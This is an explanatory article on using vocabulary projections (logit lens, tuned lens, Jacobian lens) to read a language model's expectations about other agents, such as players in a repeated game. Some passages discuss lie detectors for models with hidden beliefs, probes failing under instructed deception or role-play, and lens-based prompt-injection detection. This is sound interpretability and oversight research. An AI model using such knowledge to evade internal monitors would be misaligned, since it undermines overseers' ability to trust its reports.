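# Reading a language model's beliefs about other agents by projecting its hidden states onto the vocabulary

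## What is a language model's belief about another agent?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Much of the text it reads is about other agents, such as characters in a story, opponents in a game, people in a transaction log, or other AI systems working on the same task. Predicting such text well usually requires some expectation of what each agent will do, and a model can have that expectation without writing it down. Vocabulary projection is a family of methods that convert the vectors a model computes while reading into scores over words. Researchers treat those scores as evidence about what the model expects. Whether the scores amount to beliefs depends on what "belief" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

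### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Contemporary language models use an architecture called the transformer. The model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the vector at each position separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones, so the vector at a player's name cannot contain information from the words that follow it.

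The vector at one token position after one layer is the hidden state, which many papers call the residual stream at that point. To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state at the last position after the last layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores called logits, one per token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

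$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over all the tokens being compared. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "cooperate" and "defect" are the only tokens compared, "cooperate" has a probability of 80% when its logit is 1.39 higher, and 50% when the two logits are equal.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) uses a mid-sized model with 48 layers, hidden states of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt, the model computes 48,000 hidden states, only one of which is used directly to predict the next word. Vocabulary projection uses the rest by mapping a hidden state from any layer to scores over the same vocabulary.

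### Ana, Ben and Cleo

Suppose a model reads the log of a repeated game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Ana cooperates in 80% of the rounds, Ben in 50% and Cleo in 20%. Nobody asks the model about any of them. It then goes on to its next task, which might be choosing a move against Ana or summarising the game.

"The model's belief about Ana" could mean what the model expects Ana to do, or what kind of player it takes her to be. We call this the expectation, and it is the main subject here. For Ana, the log supports a value of about 80%. Das and Dube use "belief" in this sense, for the probability their model gave to each of several strategies its opponent might be following. The model played the Prisoner's Dilemma against one unnamed opponent at a time. In this game, defecting pays each player more in any single round, although both do better if both cooperate.

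The phrase could also mean what the model takes Ana to believe. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's beliefs theory of mind. If Ana never saw the rounds in which Cleo defected, Ana may expect Cleo to cooperate while the model expects Cleo to defect. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example with a character called Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the text described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the text said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first and added that this was wrong, so the belief it gave Pat differed from its own expectation.

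Finally there is the report: what the model writes when someone asks how often Ana cooperates.

Measurements can fail to distinguish a model's expectations about an agent, the beliefs it attributes to that agent, and its reports about the agent. If a projection at Ana's name produces the word "trust", it could reflect an expectation that Ana is trustworthy or an attributed belief that Ben is. Expectations and reports are also hard to separate. Das and Dube split the model's written reasoning into sentences and inserted a multiple-choice question about the opponent after each one. They then applied the unembedding matrix to the final-layer hidden state and took the softmax over the answer letters. The resulting probability comes from the model's internals, but it is still the answer to a question, so it is closer to a report than to what the model expects of another agent when nobody is asking.

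### Why not simply ask?

Asking a model what it believes is easy and works for some purposes, but the model generates its answer by predicting text, as it does all its output. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a model asked for its belief probably does not look up an internal record. It only has to produce a reasonable answer of the kind its training favoured. Economists who distrust what people tell them can offer bets, or pay forecasters according to their accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it is unclear whether a model would care about money even if it could be paid.

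Adding a question such as "How often does Ana cooperate?" to a log also changes the model's input, and the model may then work out an answer that played no part in its earlier moves. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, note that fine-tuning could also teach a model to state probabilities that differ systematically from the quantities governing its decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the practical risk with a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. The model could give respectable reasons for a recommendation that was based on race or gender, and an employer would have no good way to tell without some view of the model's internals.

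The best evidence on the other side is in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave several models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. One domain was Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. Some prompts asked for the probability that a given player was the werewolf, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and tested how well it predicted held-out answers. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of the fitted number's predictive performance for the most capable models, but much less for weak ones. Yamin and colleagues found a compatible result in clinical diagnosis, where reported probabilities left out some information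 that showed up in the models' decisions, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

Asking a strong model already works rather well when questions are allowed and the model has no reason to slant its answer, so an internal readout has to do better than asking in those conditions. The results do not cover the case of Ana, whom nobody asks about, because all 16 outputs were responses to prompts about the werewolf.

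### A working definition

Andreas argues that the people who wrote a model's training text disagree about so much that there is little reason to expect a model trained on all of it to have one coherent opinion. But a single document usually has a single author with a more or less consistent outlook, so a model predicts the document better if it can infer who is writing. Andreas therefore claims that models, while predicting words, sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent that produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. Andreas also claims that these representations causally affect what the model predicts.

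Andreas's toy demonstration uses an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on 10,000 short articles without telling it who wrote each one. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network behaved like a particular author within one article, even though it had no consistent set of beliefs overall.

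A belief of this kind therefore belongs to an agent modelled in a context, not to the model's weights. The model has expectations about Ana while it is processing the log, and a second copy reading a different log would expect something else. Even two runs on the same log may produce different expectations. When Smolin and Wilder had a model reason several times from the same starting text and then asked it for a probability, about half of the variation in its answers was associated with which piece of reasoning preceded them. A number for "the model's belief about Ana" therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the text the model had read and the position of the measurement.

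Andreas is mostly concerned with what a represented agent believes or wants. Ana's tendency to cooperate is a different sort of property, because it is true of her whether or not she knows it. In an experiment he reviews that is closer to this case, Belinda Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of two language models that read laboratory protocols and text adventures. The classifiers recovered facts about the objects in the text, such as whether a beaker was full, with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited the representation of a full beaker to make it empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour from it. If a model can keep track of a beaker, it might keep track of a player too, though it would have to infer a rate of cooperation from many rounds, which requires more than tracking a fact about one object.

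Under the working definition, a model's belief about Ana is an internal state that forms in response to the text the model has read, carries information about how Ana behaves, and affects what the model goes on to produce. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) similarly define beliefs as any representations of concepts that emerge inside a model in response to an input, and characterise them by their role in guiding behaviour. They prefer this to defining a belief as whatever the model holds true, because researchers find it hard to separate what is true from what the model represents as true.

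The drawback of this definition is its breadth. If a prompt says that according to the BBC the capital of France is New York, a model may form representations of both Paris and New York, and the definition counts both as competing beliefs. A concept that the model is rejecting would also qualify. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues deal with this by averaging over every layer and every step of the generated text, so that a passing mention counts for little. A single readout at Ana's name doesn't include this averaging, so a passing mention could count as a belief.

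### What the four criteria ask of a score for Ana

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a stricter standard, with four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They were writing about the truth of sentences, so the natural sentence to test here is "Ana will cooperate in the next round". Suppose a researcher has used a projection to compute a belief score for this sentence, a number between 0 and 1.

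**Accuracy** requires the score to be right where the model is in a position to know. For degrees of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein want good performance on a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the probability they actually hold. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If Ana goes on cooperating 80% of the time, a score of $q$ has an expected penalty of $0.8(1-q)^2 + 0.2q^2$, which is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$, 0.20 at $q = 1$, and lowest at $q = 0.8$, where it is 0.16. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones but decided against it, chiefly because reasonableness is hard to test in a model trained on much of the internet. That objection is much weaker here because the experimenter wrote the log and can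 calculate what a careful reader should conclude from it.

**Coherence** means that the score is logically consistent and changes little under rephrasing. If "Ana will cooperate" gets 0.8, "Ana will defect" should get 0.2, and "Ana will keep to the deal" should get about 0.8. A softmax over just the two words "cooperate" and "defect" always gives numbers that add up to one, so that sum is not evidence about the model. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the measure to extend to compound sentences such as "Ana will cooperate and Cleo will defect", which a projection onto single tokens has no obvious way of scoring.

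**Uniformity** requires one decoding procedure to work across subjects. The same layer and pair of words should work for Ana, Ben and Cleo, and ideally the method should also work for other traits, such as honesty. If the researcher uses layer 20 for Ana and layer 31 for Cleo because those layers happen to give the right answers, the score fails this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that the requirement is partly pragmatic. A model might represent the three players in three unrelated ways and still, in some sense, have beliefs about them, but nobody could read those beliefs in a new case.

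**Use** requires the model to rely on the state when it produces output. The direct test is to edit the hidden states so that Ana's score drops from 0.8 to 0.2, after which the model should start to treat Ana as it treats Cleo. How it treats each player depends on its aims. If it expects Ana to cooperate, a model that returns favours will cooperate with her, while a model that exploits cooperative players will defect. Yamin and colleagues propose a test that doesn't assume any particular aims. For a given score, the model's moves should carry no further information about what Ana will do, and the moves should shift systematically as the score changes. They applied this test to probabilities that models stated in words, but it can be applied to a number from any source. A separate empirical literature examines whether models act on what a projection reads out.

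Real methods tend to meet some of the criteria better than others. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applies all four to classifiers trained on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers seemed to satisfy accuracy and use, but coherence only in part. The evidence for use was that their output stayed stable when the model was instructed to deceive, and that they detected the model denying things it very likely knew. This is weaker evidence than editing the hidden states would provide.

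### A decoded signal need not be a belief

The four criteria grew out of the failure of two probing methods. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method due to Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained a probe (a small classifier that takes hidden states as input) to tell true statements from false ones. The rebuilt probe was right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right 37 to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Training on some negated sentences raised this to only 53 to 60%. The second method, which needs no labels and only requires a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, did no better than chance. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect the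 word "not".

These probes classify statements of fact, but the same problem arises with beliefs about agents. Many properties coincide with truth on any set of sentences that people can label with confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include being widely believed, being easy to verify online and being "believed by person X". A score of 0.8 for Ana could similarly track something that only correlates with her behaviour in this log, such as how often the word "cooperate" appears near her name, or what Ben says about her.

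Their second objection would stand even if the decoded probabilities were perfect. Suppose a forecaster gets all her information from an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. She reverses every tip and does very well. All the information in her forecasts comes from her uncle, but the forecasts are not his beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own bad predictions. A probe is like the forecaster because it is trained to give accurate output, whatever the model itself does with the information. A projection through the model's own unembedding matrix is less exposed to this objection, since no part of it has been fitted to the right answers. But a researcher who tries forty layers and a dozen word pairs until the scores come out at 80, 50 and 20 has fitted the projection to the answers by hand.

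Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that models lack beliefs. They argue that a system's goal does not determine the means it uses, in reply to the view that a next-word predictor cannot care about truth. Their later paper uses evolution as an example. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans often track the truth. Similarly, keeping count of Ana's moves is a good way for a model to predict the next line of the log.

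Lie detection has not become dependable since. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs that he had verified in their written reasoning, and tested four lie detectors on them. Both detectors that read hidden states lost much of their accuracy, and he concluded that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters who deny well-known facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and found that many of the eight probes they evaluated failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. Role-play is also a problem when reading a model's beliefs about other agents. If a model plays a suspicious character while reading the log, it may show a low score for Ana, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the suspicion is only the character's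 or would remain once the role-play stopped.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that even a representation meeting all four criteria might be an acceptance rather than a belief. An acceptance is a premise that an agent acts on for present purposes without necessarily believing it. For example, a model might proceed as if Ana will cooperate because the stakes are low and checking takes effort. Acceptances guide output, appear in many domains and have to cohere to some degree, so they can meet the criteria. On Friedman and Duede's account, beliefs respond to evidence and stay stable across contexts, while acceptances change with the stakes. This suggests a test in which Ana's log stays fixed but the penalty for being wrong about her increases. If the score falls when only the payoffs have changed, it was not measuring a belief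 about how often she cooperates.

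## How does vocabulary projection turn a hidden state into words?

The unembedding matrix works on vectors in the form they take after the last layer. Halfway through the network, the hidden state at Ana's name has the right length for that matrix, but it may store its information in different directions. A projection therefore needs some way of getting from the middle of the network to the end. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, write the logit lens and the tuned lens as one formula, and the J-lens has the same shape:

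$$q = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(Mh + b)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The readout $q$ contains one probability for each token in the vocabulary. Only the matrix $M$ and the vector $b$ differ between the projections.

| Projection | $M$ | $b$ | What researchers fit | What the readout estimates |
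|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity matrix | 0 | nothing | the next token, if the model skipped its remaining layers |
| Tuned lens | trained matrix $A$ | trained vector | $A$ and $b$, to match the model's final prediction | the next token the model will go on to predict |
| J-lens | average derivative $J$ | 0 | nothing by training; they compute $J$ from sample texts | words the hidden state disposes the model to say, now or later |

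### The logit lens

A pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post on the forum LessWrong. The method applies the last step of the model to an earlier hidden state and changes nothing else:

$$q = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

This can work because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. If the remaining layers added nothing, $h$ would reach the end unchanged and the readout would be the model's actual prediction. The estimate is usually good near the output, where only a few additions remain, but often fails in earlier layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) attributes these failures to the logit lens treating all layers as if they shared one coordinate system, when earlier layers have not yet rotated their contents into the coordinates of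 the output.

A meaningless readout from an early layer is therefore ambiguous. The model may not have computed anything about Ana yet, or it may have stored that information in a direction that $W_U$ maps to unrelated words.

### The tuned lens

Nora Belrose and colleagues published the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for the change of coordinates. For each layer, they trained a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$:

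$$q = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(Ah + b)\big)$$

The training target is the model's own final prediction $P$ at the same position, so the method needs no labels. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $P$ and the readout:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the model's final output gives "played" 90% and "paused" 10%, and the lens gives each of them 50%, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. A trained lens thus predicts the model's output from only one intermediate vector.

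One early application was detecting prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. Belrose and colleagues showed that an injection disturbs the predictions decoded from intermediate layers before it disturbs the output. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the test with larger models. They fitted outlier detectors to the layer-by-layer readouts on clean multiple-choice prompts, then scored how well the detectors picked out attacked prompts. The score was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, detectors using trained lenses scored 0.80 on one set of science questions and 0.67 on another, while those using the logit lens scored 0.68 and 0.56. The trained lenses therefore recovered information on these tasks that the logit lens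 lost. That information was about whether a prompt was unusual, and the study did not try to read out the model's expectations about an agent.

A trained lens for hidden states of length $d$ has $d^2 + d$ parameters. In the 48-layer model that Das and Dube used, where $d$ is 5,120, the lenses would have about 26 million parameters per layer and 1.26 billion across all layers. According to Pettyjohn and colleagues, earlier researchers had applied trained lenses only to models of up to 20 billion parameters. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduced the number of parameters by restricting $A$ to the identity matrix plus a correction built from two thin matrices. This let them train 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter model, covering attention and feed-forward components as well as the residual stream.

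To check that this restriction did little harm, they trained a two-matrix lens for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. It had as many weights as the ordinary tuned lens, and the two lenses matched the model's final predictions about equally well, with average divergences of 0.539 and 0.543. But averaged over the layers, they ranked the same token first only 79% of the time. With a thinner correction, the agreement was 89% at the last layer and 57% at the first. These percentages may not carry over to other models, because the training was short (1,000 steps) and GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. Still, two lenses can be equally accurate by the standard measure and give different top words for the same hidden state, especially early in the network.

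The other difficulty is that a tuned lens is trained to output the word the model will eventually predict, even if the hidden state at that layer mainly holds something else. If the model is partway through a calculation, the lens may predict the answer from context and leave out the intermediate step. Pettyjohn and colleagues, whose own lenses are of this kind, relay the observation that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" of intermediate representations. At Ana's name in the game log, the eventual prediction is probably a verb such as "played", and training a lens to predict that verb does little to make it show what the model expects Ana to play.

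### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The lens replaces the trained matrix with an average of derivatives.

Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in $h$, the hidden state at Ana's name. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at Ana's name and, through attention, the final-layer vectors at the words that follow. For any one of these positions, the Jacobian is a $d \times d$ table of derivatives, where $d$ is the length of each vector. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in $h$ changes.

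The J-lens averages these tables. Write $h_s$ for the hidden state at position $s$ in the chosen layer, where the change is made, and $z_u$ for the final-layer vector at position $u$, where its effect appears. The definition that Yan and colleagues give then becomes

$$J = \underset{\text{texts},\; s,\; u \ge s}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_s}, \qquad q = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(Jh)\big)$$ The average runs over all starting positions, all positions at or after them, and a sample of texts. This produces one fixed matrix per layer, which a researcher can then apply to any hidden state from that layer, including states from texts outside the sample.

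Averaging over many unrelated texts removes effects that are specific to one context. For example, if a log contains the sentence "Cleo always does the opposite of Ana", a change that makes the model more likely to write "cooperate" about Ana might make it write "defect" about Cleo on the next line. Such reversals should mostly cancel out across texts, so the average shows how strongly a direction in $h$ makes the model produce a particular word in general.

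Averaging over later positions makes the readout reflect a hidden state's effects on later words as well as on the next one. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, illustrates this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model has no access to the words that follow, so it looks up much of its stored information about him, including basketball and Chicago. The word "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Jordan" but quite likely to come a few words later, and later positions can retrieve it. There is therefore reason to expect "basketball" to appear at the name with a lens that counts effects on later words, but not with one that estimates only the next token.

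For the same reason, the J-lens is appealing for reading a model's expectations about Ana. Her name comes before the text describes what she does, and the word that would reveal the expectation is rarely the next one. But while a logit-lens probability for "cooperate" estimates how likely that word is to come next, a high J-lens score only indicates that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce the word at some point, not when it would appear or whom it would describe.

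Researchers compute the J-lens from sample texts rather than training it. Each text requires one backward pass (a run through the network in reverse that yields derivatives) for every number in the hidden state. According to the review, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts, but their checks showed that ten worked almost as well and that even one gave respectable results. For a model with hidden states of 5,120 numbers, ten texts require 51,200 backward passes. The reviewer built a lens from four texts for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, although the reviewer had not checked it closely.

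### A worked example with three words

In a toy model, each hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary is "played", "cooperate" and "defect". The unembedding rows for these words are $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. A positive first number in the final-layer hidden state therefore raises the score of "played", while the second number raises the score of "cooperate" if positive and "defect" if negative.

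A middle layer produces $h = (2, 1)$ at Ana's name. Normalisation divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries, here $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$, which gives $(1.26, 0.63)$. Multiplying this by the unembedding rows gives logits of 2.53 for "played", 1.26 for "cooperate" and −1.26 for "defect", so the logit lens ranks "played" first.

For the J-lens, suppose that in the sample texts a change in $h$ has these average effects on the final-layer vector at the same position and at a later one:

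$$J_{\text{now}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{later}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first number in $h$ mostly affects the word that comes next, and the second has its main effect further on. If the two cases count equally, their average is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (0.8,\; 1.6)$$

After normalisation this becomes $(0.63, 1.26)$, and the logits are 1.26 for "played", 2.53 for "cooperate" and −2.53 for "defect", so the J-lens ranks "cooperate" first.

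A tuned lens trained for the same layer would reflect that "played" nearly always follows a name. Suppose training left $A$ as the identity matrix and set $b = (2, 0)$, which pushes every readout towards "played".

| | "played" | "cooperate" | "defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 77% | 22% | 2% |
| Tuned lens | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| J-lens | 22% | 78% | under 1% |

If Cleo's hidden state is $(2, -1)$, the scores for "cooperate" and "defect" swap in every row, and the scores for "played" stay the same. All three projections therefore contain the difference between Ana and Cleo. A researcher who compared the scores for "cooperate" and "defect" would find it with any of them, but one who looked only at the top word would find it only with the J-lens.

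The 78% is close to Ana's true cooperation rate of 80% only because of the numbers chosen. Doubling every entry in the unembedding matrix would raise it to 93% without changing the ranking or the model's information about Ana. Normalisation also removes the length of the vector, so a hidden state of $(4, 2)$ would give the same logit-lens and J-lens readouts as $(2, 1)$. If a model recorded stronger evidence about Ana by lengthening the whole vector, neither readout would show it.

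### Can the J-lens find what a model has not said?

To test whether a lens can read hidden states, researchers need prompts for which they already know what the model must represent. Gurnee and colleagues used six kinds of task that require an unstated intermediate step: association, multi-step factual questions, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. Yan and colleagues later reused them. The review gives the example "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". To answer "Paris", a model presumably has to identify France, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If "France" ranks high in the readout at a middle layer, the lens has found an intermediate result that the model computed.

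The comparison between the lenses persuaded the reviewer that the J-lens does better than the logit lens. In one arithmetic result that seemed especially convincing, the intermediate values in a multi-step calculation appeared in separate bands of layers, in the order the calculation needs them. A second method, which estimated directions for the values from average differences in hidden states and did not use the J-lens, pointed to the same bands. More abstract readouts also impressed the reviewer. In one, the lens showed that the model had recognised a fluorescent protein from its amino acid sequence. In another, words summarising the grief in a sentence appeared at its full stop.

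Most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens came from including later positions in the average. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the average to the present token, the J-lens only mildly outperformed the logit lens. The review also reports an impression that even this restricted version gave better readouts in earlier layers. The tests could easily miss that improvement, because a concept may still be present in late layers, where the logit lens already works well.

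One objection to the France example also applies to reading beliefs about people. A model might have a general direction for Frenchness, from which it reaches both "France" and "Paris". Then "France" could rank high because the model is already working toward "Paris", without France being a separate step. The reviewer thought this unlikely for Anthropic's models, because swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers changed the answer more effectively than swapping the answer itself. Similarly, "cooperate" might rank high for Ana because the hidden state contains something related, such as friendliness or the general subject of cooperation games.

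The reviewer then worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They computed derivatives on 25 texts of 128 tokens each, mostly from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They skipped the first four tokens of each text, where hidden states were unusually large, and measured effects at the second-to-last layer. They had to write new test questions for this weaker model, so their scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

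| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Outcome reported in the review |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | replicated |
| Typing errors | replicated |
| Association | low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others; counted as a replication |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | moderate success |
| Multi-step facts | ambiguous, since the France-and-Paris objection could explain the result |
| Poetry | failed |
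| Arithmetic | failed |

The reviewer concluded that the core claims had replicated and attributed the two failures to either experimenter error or the weaker model. This fairly summarizes the broad pattern, but the tests that failed or stayed ambiguous were the ones that most clearly require a model to compute in steps. An expectation about Ana, which a model has to infer from many rounds, is closer to those cases than to a typing error. So the replication gives some reason to think that the J-lens works on open models, but less reason to assume that it will show an inferred rate of cooperation.

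The clearest limit of all three projections is that they give one score per vocabulary token, so a concept without a single-token name has no score of its own. The review gives the example of the number twenty-two, which many models split into separate digits although they probably have a direction for the whole number. It also suggests that "reward hacking" (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) may be hard to read because it has no single token and "reward" alone is ambiguous. Traits of agents raise the same problem, because although "honest" may well be one token in a given model, no model has a token for "cooperates only after being cooperated with".

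The vocabulary can also help, because Qwen has many Chinese tokens that each hold a whole phrase. While using the lens, the reviewer's group found four that mean roughly "what does this mean" or "this sentence". These appeared on ambiguous text such as crossword clues, puns and lines of verse, most often at punctuation and line breaks, and became much less prominent when the researchers added words that made the context clear. The reviewer calls the finding preliminary. If it holds up, a J-lens readout can include words for what the model is doing with a text as well as for what the text is about, and the end of a line in Ana's log may be as good a place to apply the lens as her name.

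Beyond the vocabulary problem, the reviewer expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, partly because averaging over ordinary text is a crude way to find a direction. The reviewer recommends using it to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, which researchers must then confirm by other means.

### Why average derivatives instead of fitting a regression?

The tuned lens and the J-lens both approximate the rest of the network with a matrix, but they give different words because, according to the review, they respond differently to correlation. The tuned lens is fitted by regression, so its estimate includes whatever usually accompanies a hidden state, such as the related concepts that the last layer often represents when an earlier layer represents basketball. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a tiny change in the hidden state.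 That change is too small to set off the further processing that a full-strength representation of basketball would cause, so the related concepts don't appear in the result.

Yan and colleagues seem at first to contradict this. They consider the function $f$ that takes a hidden state to the average of the present and later final-layer states, and ask which matrix $W^*$ approximates it best across all the data in the sense of least squares. They then show that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in many dimensions), the average derivative equals that regression matrix exactly:

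$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1} = W^*$$

The one-dimensional version is short. Let $p$ be the probability density of $h$. Integration by parts turns the average slope of $f$ into an average of its values:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(h)\,\frac{p'(h)}{p(h)}\right]$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $p'(h)/p(h)$ is $-(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$. The right-hand side then becomes the covariance of $f(h)$ and $h$ divided by the variance of $h$, which is the slope of the linear regression of $f(h)$ on $h$.

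Take $f(h) = h^3$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If $h$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 and the regression slope is 0.6. Real hidden states are not exactly Gaussian, so some gap between the two should remain. No matrix can remove a second error, which arises because the true function is curved. On Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues measured both errors and found that they shrank as the source layer got closer to the output. They think this explains why J-lens readouts from early layers are often meaningless.

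Even with this theorem, the J-lens and the tuned lens are not equivalent. The tuned lens matches the next-token prediction at one position, while $f$ averages over later positions too. The proof also treats the later states as a function of the single hidden state $h$, but in a transformer they also depend on the hidden states at other tokens, which carry related information. Suppose the final score for "cooperate" is $h + c$, where $h$ is what the state at Ana's name contributes and $c$ comes from a remark by Ben elsewhere in the log. If $c$ rises by 0.8 on average when $h$ rises by 1, a regression on $h$ gives a slope of 1.8. The derivative is 1, because changing the state at Ana's name does not change what Ben said. This gap is the same even if all the variables are Gaussian, so the review's explanation still holds. The derivative is the better choice here for reading beliefs about one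 agent, since it leaves out information that the hidden state at her name does not supply.

### Which words does the average favour?

The definition of $J$ weights every pair of positions equally, but some derivatives are far larger than others. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the derivative for each pair in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. This concentration increased towards the output. Many of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or to a near neighbour, so they mainly concerned the next word. Others involved a few special positions that either influenced many later tokens or were influenced by many earlier ones. In practice, "now or later" often means now or very soon, with occasional longer links through those special positions.

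They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs only. All versions used the same 200 texts from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They scored each version in two ways. For next-word prediction, they counted the consecutive layers, starting at the output and going back, at which the top token was the word that actually came next. For intermediate concepts, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known concept appeared among the top ten tokens.

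| Pairs of positions included | Next-word score | Intermediate-concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Keeping the strongest fifth of the pairs raised the average concept score by about 18%. Much of the gain came from multilingual prompts, where the score rose from 40.1 to 48.4, while the score for multi-step facts fell slightly. Leaving out same-position pairs lowered both the concept score and the next-word prediction score. Yan and colleagues had hoped this would isolate longer-range concepts from next-word prediction, and they concluded that the two are more closely connected than their pictures of the derivatives had suggested.

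In Yan and colleagues' tests, the lens built from same-position pairs kept 91% of the full version's concept score. This is hard to reconcile with the review's account of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, in which later positions supplied most of the improvement over the logit lens. Both findings could be right, because the two studies used different models and scores, and Yan and colleagues did not compare their lenses with the logit lens. Yan and colleagues also describe their work as unfinished, and their table gives no margins of error. Still, a J-lens readout depends on which derivatives went into the average. Two researchers can get different scores for "cooperate" from the same hidden state at Ana's name if they built their matrices from different pairs of positions.

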